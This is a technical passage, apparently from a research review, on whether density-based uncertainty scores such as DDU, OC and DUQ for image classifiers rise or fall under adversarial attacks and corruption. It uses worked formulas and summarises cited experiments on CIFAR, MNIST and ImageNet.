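The score rises with the loss until the prediction flips, then falls. At z = −1 it is back to its clean value, although the classifier now gives the true class a probability of only 0.25%. At the centre of the wrong cluster the score is less than half its clean value. Past the centre it rises again, and beyond z = −5 it exceeds the clean value. The slope of the score, z − 3·tanh(3z), is zero at the boundary and almost exactly at the two centres, so the score falls as the loss rises all the way from the boundary to the wrong centre.

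Whether the score can fall also depends on the clean feature. An image with a clean feature of z = 3 already has the lowest possible score, so no attack can reduce it. When the clusters have the same shape and size, the score falls below its clean value only if the features end up closer to the wrong mean than they originally were to the right one.

Clusters in real networks differ in spread, which gives the score another way to fall. The DDU score includes the term ½ log det Σ_c, which is smaller for tighter classes. If the wrong class's standard deviations are 10% smaller than the true class's in each of 512 directions, its typical member scores about 54 lower. An attack that turned a typical member of the true class into a typical member of the wrong one would lower the score by that amount, and the reverse attack would raise it by as much. The effect on the mean score then depends on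 which wrong classes the attacked images most often move into.

All of this follows from the formulas, but only experiments can show whether attacks move features into wrong clusters. There is good evidence that they do. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long after both had stopped making mistakes on the training images. By then each class's features had contracted to a tight cluster around their mean, and the class means were separated by equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse. Ten steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 then made the networks misclassify every one of these images. The attacked features landed at a small angle from the mean of the wrongly predicted class, whereas any two class means are 96 degrees apart. Su and colleagues call this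 "cluster leaping".

PGD only has to move the features away from the true class, so it could have left them between clusters rather than inside another one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the clusters, so the size of the change to the input does not explain why the features ended up there.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) saw a similar pattern in two-dimensional maps of CIFAR-10 features in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*. When an ordinary network mistook attacked images of trucks for birds, the trucks' features lay in the middle of the bird cluster. After training that pulls the features of attacked and clean images of the same class together, the trucks that still fooled the network lay at the cluster's edge. The maps were made with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances and densities, so they are better evidence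 of which cluster the features joined than of how dense their surroundings were.

Neither team computed a DDU score, and a small angle does not guarantee a high density. Su and colleagues found that the attacked features were more scattered than the clean ones and that their average length varied by class. This could matter a great deal in a collapsed network, because DDU measures deviations relative to a very tight cluster. The leap has been observed in real networks, but on this evidence the idea that it lowers the DDU score is still a conjecture.

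The leap also builds gradually through the network. When Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in an early layer, they got about 40% right, while the full network got none. A density fitted to early layers would therefore be less prone to this reversal. But clean and attacked images clustered about equally well in those layers, so such a density might also give little warning.

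### The directions that classification hardly uses

A one-feature example leaves out most of what a 512-dimensional density measures. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, split the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training features vary along them. A simple classifier using only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for random guessing.

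The pattern was reversed for detecting unfamiliar images. Kamoi and Kobayashi reached an AUROC of 0.939 for house numbers using a Mahalanobis distance with one covariance matrix for all classes. Using only the 503 minor components gave 0.941, while using only the nine major ones gave 0.881.

This limits how far a leap can lower a density score. An attacker can change the prediction by moving the features in about nine directions. Even if the attack put a typical image at the exact centre of the wrong cluster in all nine, it would lower the score by only about 4.5 points, assuming Gaussian features and clusters of equal size. By comparison, doubling the typical deviation in each of the other 503 directions would add about 750 points.

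Kamoi and Kobayashi found that FGSM images spread more widely around the nearest class mean than clean images did, even in the minor directions. In that network, the disturbance probably outweighed any reduction in the score from crossing into a wrong cluster, so the score probably rose. They tested a single ResNet with a shared covariance matrix, so the result may not carry over to DDU in every network. Still, their finding is a serious objection to the idea that crossing into a wrong cluster is enough to produce a reversal.

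### Movement that certificates miss or shrink

The certificates also point along the minor directions. They don't measure movement along the major directions, in which the training features vary a lot and on which a classifier mostly relies. If an attack moved the features only along the major directions, the OC score would stay the same at every attack strength, however wrong the predictions became.

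That would give a flat curve. For the OC score to fall, the attack must also shrink the certificate outputs. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and a single certificate (0, 1), so the score is b². The sign of the logit, a + 0.2b, decides the prediction, which is correct when the logit is positive. The clean features are (2, 0.4). The attacker lowers the logit most directly by subtracting s·(1, 0.2) from them, where s sets the size of the shift.

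| s | Features | OC score | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.4) | 0.16 | 2.08 | 0.12 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | (−1, −0.2) | 0.04 | −1.04 | 1.34 |
| 4 | (−2, −0.4) | 0.16 | −2.08 | 2.20 |
| 5 | (−3, −0.6) | 0.36 | −3.12 | 3.16 |

At s = 3 the prediction is wrong and the score is a quarter of its clean value. The score is lowest at the decision boundary and rises afterwards, nearly the reverse of the DDU example, where it peaked at the boundary. Two scores computed from the same features could therefore move in opposite directions under the same attack, so testing one would not show how the other behaves.

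For any set of certificates and a straight shift of the features by −s·d, the score is

s_OC = A − 2Bs + Ds², with A = ‖Cᵀφ‖², B = (Cᵀφ)ᵀ(Cᵀd) and D = ‖Cᵀd‖²

A is the clean score, and D measures how much of the shift the certificates register. The score falls at first only if B is positive. It then reaches its minimum at s = B/D and returns to the clean value at s = 2B/D. In the example, B is 0.08 and D is 0.04, so the minimum is at s = 2 and the score returns to the clean value at s = 4.

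The mean score over a test set can fall only if the certificate outputs carry some information about the class and the classifier uses it. A positive B for one image is not enough. If the clean value of b in the example had been −0.4, the same attack with s = 3 would have raised the score to 1.00. With b equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, the average score would rise from 0.16 to 0.52. To carry information about the class, b would have to be mostly positive for the true class and mostly negative for the other. The attack would then begin by removing that information, which shrinks the outputs.

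This condition is plausible because the minor components in the experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi allowed 20.5% accuracy instead of 10%. But the same experiment found that FGSM increased the spread in those components, and a larger spread usually means larger certificate outputs. A fall in the OC score is therefore possible in theory but still a conjecture for real networks, and the most relevant measurement is evidence against it.

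Whether the score falls also depends on how the features move. If the attacker subtracted equal amounts from both features in the example, s = 3 would move them to (−1, −2.6) and raise the score to 6.76. FGSM applies equal steps to pixels, and the network's layers determine how those steps change the features.

### Shorter and longer feature vectors

In the OC table, the features move along a straight line through the origin, so until s = 2 the attack only shortens the feature vector. Changing the length alone can change either score. Multiplying the features by t multiplies the OC score by t², so a vector that is 20% shorter has a 36% lower score. This scaling holds for any number of certificates if they have no constant terms.

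The effect on DDU is less simple. Let M be the distance of a class's mean from the origin, in units of the class's spread, and let h be the number of features. If the features of a typical member shrink by a factor t and its own class still fits best, half its squared distance is on average

½[(1 − t)²M² + t²h]

Shrinking the vector moves it away from the class mean but also shrinks the image's own random deviations from that mean, and the second effect is larger when the shrinkage is small. With h = 512 and M = 100, the score is lowest when the vector is about 5% shorter, at 12.5 points below the clean value. Beyond about 10%, the score is above the clean value. The range of shrinkage that lowers the score is wider when classes lie closer to the origin.

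The length of the feature vector has a large effect on some networks' scores. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet model, using a Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix. Images with short feature vectors received low uncertainty scores whether or not they belonged to one of the model's classes. When they shortened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images, detection got worse, and when they lengthened them, it improved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed only the length. Images of a single colour often passed as familiar because they cause little activity in the network and so produce short vectors.

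Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 removed most of the problem. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, SwinV2-B had accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO, a collection from outside ImageNet's classes. After rescaling, it accepted 31.3%. Its failures on 17 tests with simple synthetic images fell from 10 to none. Some networks gained nothing because their feature lengths were not causing a problem. DDU fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, which may absorb part of the variation in length, so the size of the effect on DDU is uncertain.

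For length to cause a reversal, attacks would have to shorten the features, as many kinds of disturbance do. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the signal in the later layers weakened as they rotated handwritten digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that a trained layer responds mainly to the few directions that training features occupy. Disturbed features lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. The same trend appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches.

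Adversarial noise had the opposite effect in Kang and colleagues' only test of it. When they attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with FGSM, the feature vectors became longer than the clean ones in every layer. They suggest that the attack may align the features more closely with the network's weights. Non-adversarial disturbances also differed in their effects. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring shortened the vectors, while random black and white specks lengthened them, perhaps because the network responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles.

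While the prediction is still right, an attacker can raise the loss by shortening the features, which brings the logits closer together and makes the classifier less sure. Once the prediction is wrong, lengthening the features raises the loss by making the classifier surer of its mistake. If this is correct, shortening would lower the scores mainly under attacks that stop near the decision boundary, and strong attacks would tend to raise them. This is a conjecture for both DDU and OC. The effect of feature length on the scores follows from arithmetic, and features have been observed to shorten under rotation, noise and blur, but the digit experiment shows that attacks don't always shorten them.

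### When the score should not fall

A weak attack may not move the features as far as the wrong cluster. In the one-feature example, any attack that stops between z = 1 and z = 0 raises the score along with the loss. An attack that stops just after the prediction flips leaves the features near the peak of the score, where the attack should be easiest to detect.

Some evidence fits this explanation poorly. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for a small change just sufficient to flip the prediction. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested detectors based on Mahalanobis distances on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, and the AUROC was 1.000 for FGSM, 0.914 for DeepFool and 0.959 for Carlini–Wagner. The attacks that should end up near the peak were the hardest to detect, probably because smaller changes disturb the minor directions less, and this disturbance affects the score more than the position between two clusters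 does. These detectors combined the scores of several layers and learned from examples of attacked images, so the results do not show how the last layer behaves on its own.

The score also rises between clusters only if few features lie there. A result in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) suggests that tightening each class's cluster during training does not automatically empty the space between them. Adding a loss term that pulls features towards their class centres lowered average AUROC for unfamiliar images from 0.948 to 0.937, which Ray attributes to compressed margins between the classes. The drop is small, and the experiment involved no attacks.

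A very strong attack can overshoot the wrong centre. In the one-feature example, the loss keeps growing past that centre, so an attacker who maximises it has no reason to stop there. As ε increases, the score would rise, fall and rise again, so an experiment that compared only clean images with very strong attacks would show an increase and miss the fall. In the OC example, the score also ends up above its clean value once s exceeds 4.

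A strict upper limit on how much the network can stretch distances would prevent the leap. With ε = 8/255 and 3,072 pixel values, an attack moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. If the network stretches distances by a factor of at most K_U, the features move by at most 1.74·K_U. In the one-feature example, the features must move by more than 1 before the score starts to fall, which a K_U below 0.57 rules out. They must move by more than 2 before the score drops below its clean value, which a K_U below 1.15 rules out.

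Spectral normalisation gives much looser limits than this. Even with a coefficient of 0.95, the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 could stretch distances by a factor of about 172. Actual networks may stretch distances far less for most images, but the bound does not rule out a large jump.

The lower bound in Mukhoti and colleagues' condition does not help much either. It requires the features to change when the image does, but a move into the wrong cluster satisfies that. It also keeps the attacked features some distance from those of every training image. But in 512 dimensions, a typical member of a Gaussian cluster lies about 23 standard deviations from the centre, so attacked features could be at the centre, where the density is highest, and still be far from those of every training image.

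Limiting how much a score can change makes it stable but does not make it follow the error. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* proves a comparable result for a network that assigns an amount of evidence to each class and treats a low total as uncertainty. If an attack changes the logarithm of each class's evidence by at most ρ, the total changes by at most a factor of e^ρ, or about 10.5% for ρ = 0.1. So when ρ is small, an attack cannot raise or lower the total much, even if it flips the prediction.

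Training on attacked images can prevent the leap. When Su and colleagues trained networks this way until the networks classified the attacked training images correctly, the features of clean and attacked images in each class gathered around the same mean, with those of the attacked images somewhat more spread out. The features of test images clustered much less, so the protection may be weaker for images the network has not seen.

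## What happens to these scores in attack experiments?

Few experiments test DDU and OC under the same attack. Zhao and Chen (2025) did so in *Post-Hoc Split-Point Self-Consistency Verification for Efficient, Unified Quantification* to compare both with their new uncertainty score. They trained VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and computed both scores from each network's last hidden layer. They then attacked the test images with FGSM at ε = 0.02, which is about 5/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In all four networks, attacked images tended to get lower OC scores and higher DDU scores than clean images.

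### DDU and OC on the same networks

The table gives the AUROC for detecting attacked images and, for comparison, for detecting OOD images, which Zhao and Chen drew from SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet.

| Training data and network | OC, attacked | OC, OOD | DDU, attacked | DDU, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.404 | 0.819 | 0.597 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.387 | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.953 |
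| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.460 | 0.776 | 0.536 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.633 | 0.844 |

Random variation does not explain the OC values below 0.5, since the reported margins for attacked images are all under 0.003. A failure to learn the training features does not explain most of them either, because in three of the four networks the same certificates ranked OOD images correctly and attacked images backwards. The exception is the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where OC also ranked OOD images backwards, so a poor fit could explain both results.

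An AUROC of 0.387 means that the attacked image had the lower score in about 61% of random pairs. The pairs consist of different images, whose scores can differ a lot even before an attack, so an AUROC this close to 0.5 could still mean that every image's score fell. If the clean scores followed a normal distribution and the attack lowered each one by 0.41 standard deviations, the AUROC would be 0.386. It would also be close to this if about a quarter of the images dropped below all the others and the rest did not change, so the AUROC alone cannot distinguish these cases.

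It also does not measure error. Zhao and Chen attacked all 10,000 test images, and the network probably still classified some of them correctly after a single FGSM step of this size. The result is strong evidence that OC can score attacked images as more familiar than clean ones, but weaker evidence that it does so for the attacked images that the network misclassifies.

Shorter feature vectors could explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, since shortening lowers the OC score but can raise the DDU score. This conjecture would also need to explain why OOD images got high OC scores in three networks, even though unfamiliar images often have short feature vectors too. Comparing the lengths of clean and attacked feature vectors in these networks would test the conjecture.

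The choice of settings may also explain the reversal. Zhao and Chen kept the default hyperparameters of each method's published code. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's score, OC, depends heavily on the number of certificates and the penalty strength, so changing either might weaken or remove the reversal. Zhao and Chen regard OC as purely an OOD detector.

These results come from a single attack strength, so they do not show how either score changes as ε grows. The AUROC values fit a steady fall in the OC score as well as a fall followed by a rise, and there is little direct evidence for this pair of scores. Zhao and Chen also prepared CIFAR test sets with ε from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.04, so the smallest non-zero ε is twice the strength used in the table. At ε = 0.4, each pixel can move by 40% of the full brightness scale, which can turn a mid-grey pixel nearly black or nearly white. People might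 struggle to recognise such an image, so a network's mistakes on it are weaker evidence of what the network failed to learn.

Their ImageNet results do not help with this question because the images they call adversarial there come from ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

### Feature density on attacked digits and photographs

An older experiment gives much more detail about density. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, expected attacked images to lie off the region that natural images occupy, and they measured whether feature density falls as a result. For an image x whose predicted class is t, they computed

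K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images of class t and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. They also computed a dropout uncertainty, which is the variance of the prediction over 50 runs of MC dropout.

They used LeNet for MNIST's handwritten digits and a 12-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 98.7% and 82.6%. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. Besides FGSM, they used three iterative attacks:

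- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, much like PGD. BIM-A stops as soon as the prediction is wrong, and BIM-B continues well past that point.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes pixels two at a time to push the prediction towards a chosen wrong class.
- The version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that they used also tries to change as few pixels as possible.

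The table shows the percentage of images that had lower density after the attack than before it, and the percentage that had higher dropout uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, lower density | MNIST, higher dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10, lower density | CIFAR-10, higher dropout uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 92.2% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| BIM-A | 98.0% | 99.2% | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| BIM-B | 90.5% | 60.7% | 98.8% | 4.0% |
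| JSMA | 98.5% | 98.7% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.4% | 98.5% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

A score based on this density would have risen for most images under every attack. The size of the disturbance does not explain the rise. For each attack, Feinman and colleagues made a matching set of images with random changes of similar size. The attacked images also had lower density than these in 69.6% of cases for FGSM on CIFAR-10, and in at least 76.8% for every other combination of attack and dataset.

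This is the best evidence against a general claim that density-based scores fall under attack. It also agrees with DDU's results in Zhao and Chen's experiment, where attacked images scored slightly higher on average.

Yet the same table implies that many individual images were misclassified without losing feature density. After FGSM, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 7.0% of the images correctly, and density had not fallen for 29.9%. Even if all the correctly classified images were among that 29.9%, at least 22.9% of the images were misclassified while their features moved to an equally dense or denser region. The minimum for BIM-A is 23.0%. On MNIST, the minimum is zero for FGSM and 2.0% for BIM-A.

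One difference is that Feinman and colleagues' density includes only the predicted class, while DDU's adds up the densities of all the classes. This probably matters little. In a few MNIST examples, the densities under the true class and the wrong class were about equal near the point where the prediction changed. Adding two equal densities doubles the total, which lowers −log q by only 0.69.

The two methods also measure distance differently, which could matter more. Feinman and colleagues used the same σ in every direction, whereas DDU magnifies movement in directions where the training features hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that FGSM increases the spread of features in those directions. If the same happened in Feinman and colleagues' networks, a DDU score would have risen for even more images than those whose density fell.

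### Continuing past the decision boundary

BIM-A and BIM-B are a natural test of whether an uncertainty score rises near the boundary and then falls as the features enter the wrong class's cluster. BIM-A leaves each image just across the boundary, where the feature density should be low. BIM-B pushes the image further past the boundary, so the density should rise again.

The MNIST results lean slightly in that direction. Density fell for 98.0% of images under BIM-A and 90.5% under BIM-B. Feinman and colleagues also tracked density at each step of BIM for a few digits. The density under the true class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the prediction changed. An uncertainty score based on the larger of the two densities would therefore rise until about the crossing and then fall, while the attack kept raising the loss.

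This reversal is compatible with the percentages in the table, which compare only the start and the end. After BIM-B, nine out of ten digits were still in less dense regions than before the attack, so the fall in the score usually did not cancel the earlier rise. A user with a fixed threshold might still catch many of these digits. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) observed a similar rise and fall in dropout and ensemble scores.

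The CIFAR-10 results do not fit this account. Continuing the attack past the boundary increased the share of images with lower density from 76.4% to 98.8%. Dropout uncertainty fell for 96% of the images, which suggests that the network's wrong predictions had become very confident.

BIM-B may have pushed the features through the wrong cluster and out the other side, where the last layer would be even more confident but few training images would be nearby. Or each extra step may have added some disturbance in directions that classification hardly uses. In either case, the density score stayed high for images that looked safe by the dropout score, which is an advantage of density over dropout on strong attacks, at least in this network.

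### Detectors built from Mahalanobis distances

In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed using Mahalanobis distances to detect attacked images. Such detectors can work very well, and Kamoi and Kobayashi reported high AUROC values for them.

Those results are consistent with the idea that attacked features can look familiar, because the detectors combine several layers using weights learned from attacked images. Suppose attacked images have unusually large distances in an early layer and unusually small ones in the last layer. The detector can give the early distance a positive weight and the last one a negative weight, so that both help to identify an attack. DDU cannot make this adjustment, because it always treats low density in one layer as high uncertainty.

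Feinman and colleagues' final detector benefits from training in the same way. It combines density and dropout uncertainty using weights learned from images attacked with all four methods, and it reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. The hardest case was FGSM on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.722, which is consistent with density not falling for a large share of those images.

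Flipping a reversed score would not solve the problem either. For the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, it would raise the OC score's AUROC for attacked images from 0.404 to 0.596 but lower its AUROC for OOD images from 0.819 to 0.181. A user who faced both kinds of input would need to treat both unusually low and unusually high scores as suspicious.

*USAD* (2026) takes a related approach with groups of images. One of its two statistics compares the variance of the features in a group with the variance among clean images. This can detect an attack even when it makes the features more concentrated instead of more spread out. The other statistic adds small random noise to each image and measures how much its features vary. The hypothesis is that the features of attacked images vary more than those of clean ones, even when they lie in a familiar region.

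These statistics do not require an attack to move features into sparse regions, but the variance comparison needs a group of images, so it cannot be used to decide whether to accept a single prediction. A harmless change in the mix of inputs, such as a run of photographs that all show the same kind of truck, could also change the variance. A statistic can detect attacks well without being a useful uncertainty score, because detecting an attack is a different task from measuring a model's ignorance.

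### When the prediction and the score use the same distance

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), a relative of DDU, learns a central point, or centroid, for each class. It predicts the class whose centroid is closest to the image's features and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues tested DUQ with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks with perturbation limits from ε = 1/255 to 8/255.

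An attack on DUQ's prediction reportedly also lowers its uncertainty, with no need for a larger change to the image. This happens because an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to move the image's features closer to a wrong centroid than to the right one, and the uncertainty falls as the features approach that wrong centroid.

DUQ's usual training loss strengthens this effect. For each class c, the network computes a similarity K_c, which equals 1 at the class's centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. If y is the true class, the loss is

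L = −log K_y − Σ log(1 − K_c)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. As the features approach a wrong centroid, that class's K_c approaches 1 and its term in the loss grows without limit. The wrong centroid is thus a point of extremely high loss and zero uncertainty. An ordinary softmax loss has no such peak at the centre of a wrong cluster.

The uncertainty score still does not have to fall. The first term of the loss grows when the features move away from the true centroid in any direction, including away from every class. An attack that stops just after the prediction changes can also leave the features far from the centroids of both the true and the predicted class. The score falls more easily under attack in DUQ than in DDU, so DUQ's results do not carry over directly to DDU.

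The effective range of ε in this experiment may also be narrower than it appears. Ledda and colleagues list ten attack steps of size 0.001 for DUQ. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the attack starts from the original image, no pixel can move by more than 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Raising ε from 3/255 to 8/255 would then make no difference, and a curve that levelled off in that range would reflect the attack's settings.

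To test OOD inputs, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100 and measured the system's accuracy when it rejected its most uncertain images. Small perturbations targeting the uncertainty score itself made DUQ much worse at choosing which images to reject, though accuracy stayed above zero even at the larger perturbation limits. Ledda and colleagues suggest that OOD images start with higher uncertainty, which makes it harder to bring them very close to a centroid.

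### Why the results differ

The type of attack matters even when the changes are about the same size. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, FGSM moved images by an average Euclidean distance of 2.74 and Carlini–Wagner by 2.70, but density fell for 70% of the FGSM images and 92% of the Carlini–Wagner images. FGSM changes every pixel slightly, while this version of Carlini–Wagner concentrates its changes in a few pixels. Isolated, strongly altered pixels may produce features that ordinary photographs rarely produce, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

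The stopping rule can matter as much as the type of attack. If an experimenter stops at the first wrong prediction, the saved images lie near the decision boundary, where density and dropout scores tend to be high. Ledda and colleagues found that the rule for choosing which attacked image to keep was crucial in their tests of dropout and ensembles. Two teams with different stopping rules could therefore use the same attack, network and ε but report opposite changes in the mean score.

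Comparing attack strengths across these experiments is harder because they cover different ranges. Zhao and Chen's AUROC values come from attacks at about 5/255, and Ledda and colleagues went up to 8/255. Feinman and colleagues report the average size of the change instead of ε, but a distance of 2.74 over 3,072 pixel values requires an FGSM step of at least 0.049, or about 13/255. So a rise in one experiment and a fall in another could be two parts of the same curve. However, attack strength alone cannot explain the difference Zhao and Chen found between DDU and OC, since they computed both scores on the same attacked images.

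The choice of layer explains some of the apparent conflict with Mahalanobis detectors, which can use early layers where attacked features have not yet moved into a wrong cluster. It does not explain the differences among the other experiments, because Feinman and colleagues used the last hidden layer, as did Zhao and Chen, and DUQ also measures distances in the network's final feature space.

The network's design is the explanation with the least direct evidence. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, pairs DDU with a spectrally normalised residual network, as Mukhoti and colleagues did. Zhao and Chen attached DDU to networks trained with the ordinary classification loss, apparently without spectral normalisation, so their results may understate how well DDU works as designed.

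Of their two networks, only Wide-ResNet has residual connections. DDU's AUROC for attacked images was 0.115 higher with Wide-ResNet than with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.096 higher on CIFAR-100, while OC did slightly worse with Wide-ResNet on both datasets. DDU's gains support the view that residual connections help it, but Wide-ResNet was also more accurate and differs from VGG-16 in other ways. The DDU results also fit a 2022 warning by Postels and colleagues, cited by Gillis and Trappenberg, that the reliability of single-network scores depends on architecture and training.

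DUQ is a reason for caution about constraints in general. It normally includes a gradient penalty meant to keep the features sensitive to changes in the input. If Ledda and colleagues trained it with that penalty, the penalty did not stop attacks from lowering the uncertainty. A more informative experiment would compare the same residual network trained with and without spectral normalisation, measuring each version's DDU score and error at closely spaced attack strengths.

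Researchers running such an experiment should also state which quantity they call DDU. In *probly*'s default implementation, DDU has no score for total uncertainty, so the library uses softmax entropy to reject uncertain predictions. A rejection curve produced with that default would be labelled DDU but would not test the feature density.

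## Do the scores follow the model's errors when nobody attacks?

An attacker picks inputs that make the network wrong, so a score that fails under attack could still work on ordinary data. OOD detection and error ranking are two separate ways to test this. Error ranking requires higher scores for the model's wrong predictions than for its right ones. If DDU and OC mainly measure how unusual an input is, they should do well at OOD detection but poorly at error ranking, unless the unusual inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong.

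### How rAULC measures error ranking

One measure of error ranking is the AUROC for misclassified inputs. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, introduced another, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute it, sort the N predictions from least to most uncertain and let F(k) be the accuracy among the first k. The area under the lift curve is

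AULC = (1/N) Σ F(k)/F(N) − 1

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N. In a random order, F(k) stays close to the overall accuracy F(N), and the AULC is about zero. Dividing by the AULC of a perfect order, which puts every right prediction before every wrong one, gives the rAULC. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative if wrong predictions tend to have the lower uncertainty.

Suppose a model makes four predictions which, from least to most uncertain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The values of F(k) are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and their average is 2/3. Dividing by the overall accuracy of 1/2 and subtracting 1 gives an AULC of 0.33. A perfect order gives an AULC of 0.58, so the rAULC, which is the ratio of the two, is 0.57. The AUROC for the original order is 0.75.

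AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong prediction. In rAULC, a mistake near the front of the order lowers F(k) for every larger k, so confident mistakes lower the score most. The lowest possible rAULC, which comes from a fully reversed order, is −1 for a model with 50% accuracy and about −2.4 for one with 90%.

### OC on clean images

*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) tested OC on both tasks, measuring rAULC on clean test images and OOD detection against images from another dataset. OC was one of the methods compared with the paper's own, also called ZigZag, which feeds a network's answer back in as an extra input and treats the resulting change in the answer as uncertainty. In the table, the single network's score is its softmax entropy, and the ensemble has five networks.

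| Training data and unfamiliar data | OOD AUROC: single | OOD AUROC: OC | OOD AUROC: ensemble | rAULC: single | rAULC: OC | rAULC: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.773 | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.825 | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.583 | 0.911 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, OC was slightly better than softmax entropy at detecting house numbers and much worse at ranking the network's mistakes, as one would expect from a score that measures unfamiliarity. The two networks were almost equally accurate (89.2% and 89.0%), so the difference comes from the scores. OC's advantage at OOD detection depends on the metric. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many flagged images really are foreign, was 0.821, against 0.875 for softmax entropy. OC's deficit at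 ranking errors is much larger than either difference in OOD detection.

The result is reversed on MNIST, where OC leads on both tasks. Part of its lead at error ranking comes from a weak baseline. When Durasov and colleagues applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales the logits by one fitted constant, the single network's rAULC rose from 0.712 to 0.857, about level with OC's 0.851. Still, 0.851 is a good result, and a score that detected only foreign inputs could not have reached it on clean digits. Perhaps an MNIST network mostly misclassifies oddly written digits, so its errors fall on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 network mostly confuses ordinary-looking cats and dogs.

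On ImageNet, OC was close to chance at detecting the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-O but ranked errors fairly well. The claim about input shift predicts nearly the opposite, although most scores do poorly on ImageNet-O.

Durasov and colleagues also tested networks that predict numbers. One estimated the ratio of lift to drag for 2,000 simulated wing profiles, with the best-performing 5% held out as unfamiliar. OC detected the unfamiliar profiles with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.690 for a single network that predicts its own variance, but OC's rAULC was 0.01. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.972 and an rAULC of 0.062. Every method's rAULC was below 0.07, so OC was not unusually bad at ranking errors here.

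### DDU on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues studied deterministic uncertainty methods, which compute uncertainty from one pass through a single network. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to the test images at five severity levels. For each corruption, they pooled the clean images with all five levels and measured how well the uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions.

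Besides DDU, they tested two methods that fit Gaussians to the features. DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart, and MIR trains it to keep enough information in its features to reconstruct the input. SNGP instead replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so its uncertainty comes from its predictions.

| Method | OOD AUROC, house numbers | Error AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | rAULC, CIFAR-10-C |
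|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.829 |
| Ensemble | 0.937 | 0.850 | 0.833 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.766 |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.794 | 0.706 |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.441 |

Softmax entropy had an error AUROC of 0.782 and an rAULC of 0.708. DDU ranked errors worst of all the methods, both here and on corrupted CIFAR-100, where its rAULC was 0.339 against 0.596 for softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues call this poor calibration. They use "calibration" to mean that uncertainty sorts predictions by correctness, which is a weaker requirement than the usual one that predictions made with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time.

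The DCU results show most clearly that the two tasks differ. DCU detected house numbers almost perfectly but separated right from wrong predictions no better than softmax entropy. MC dropout was much worse at detecting house numbers but the best at separating right from wrong predictions.

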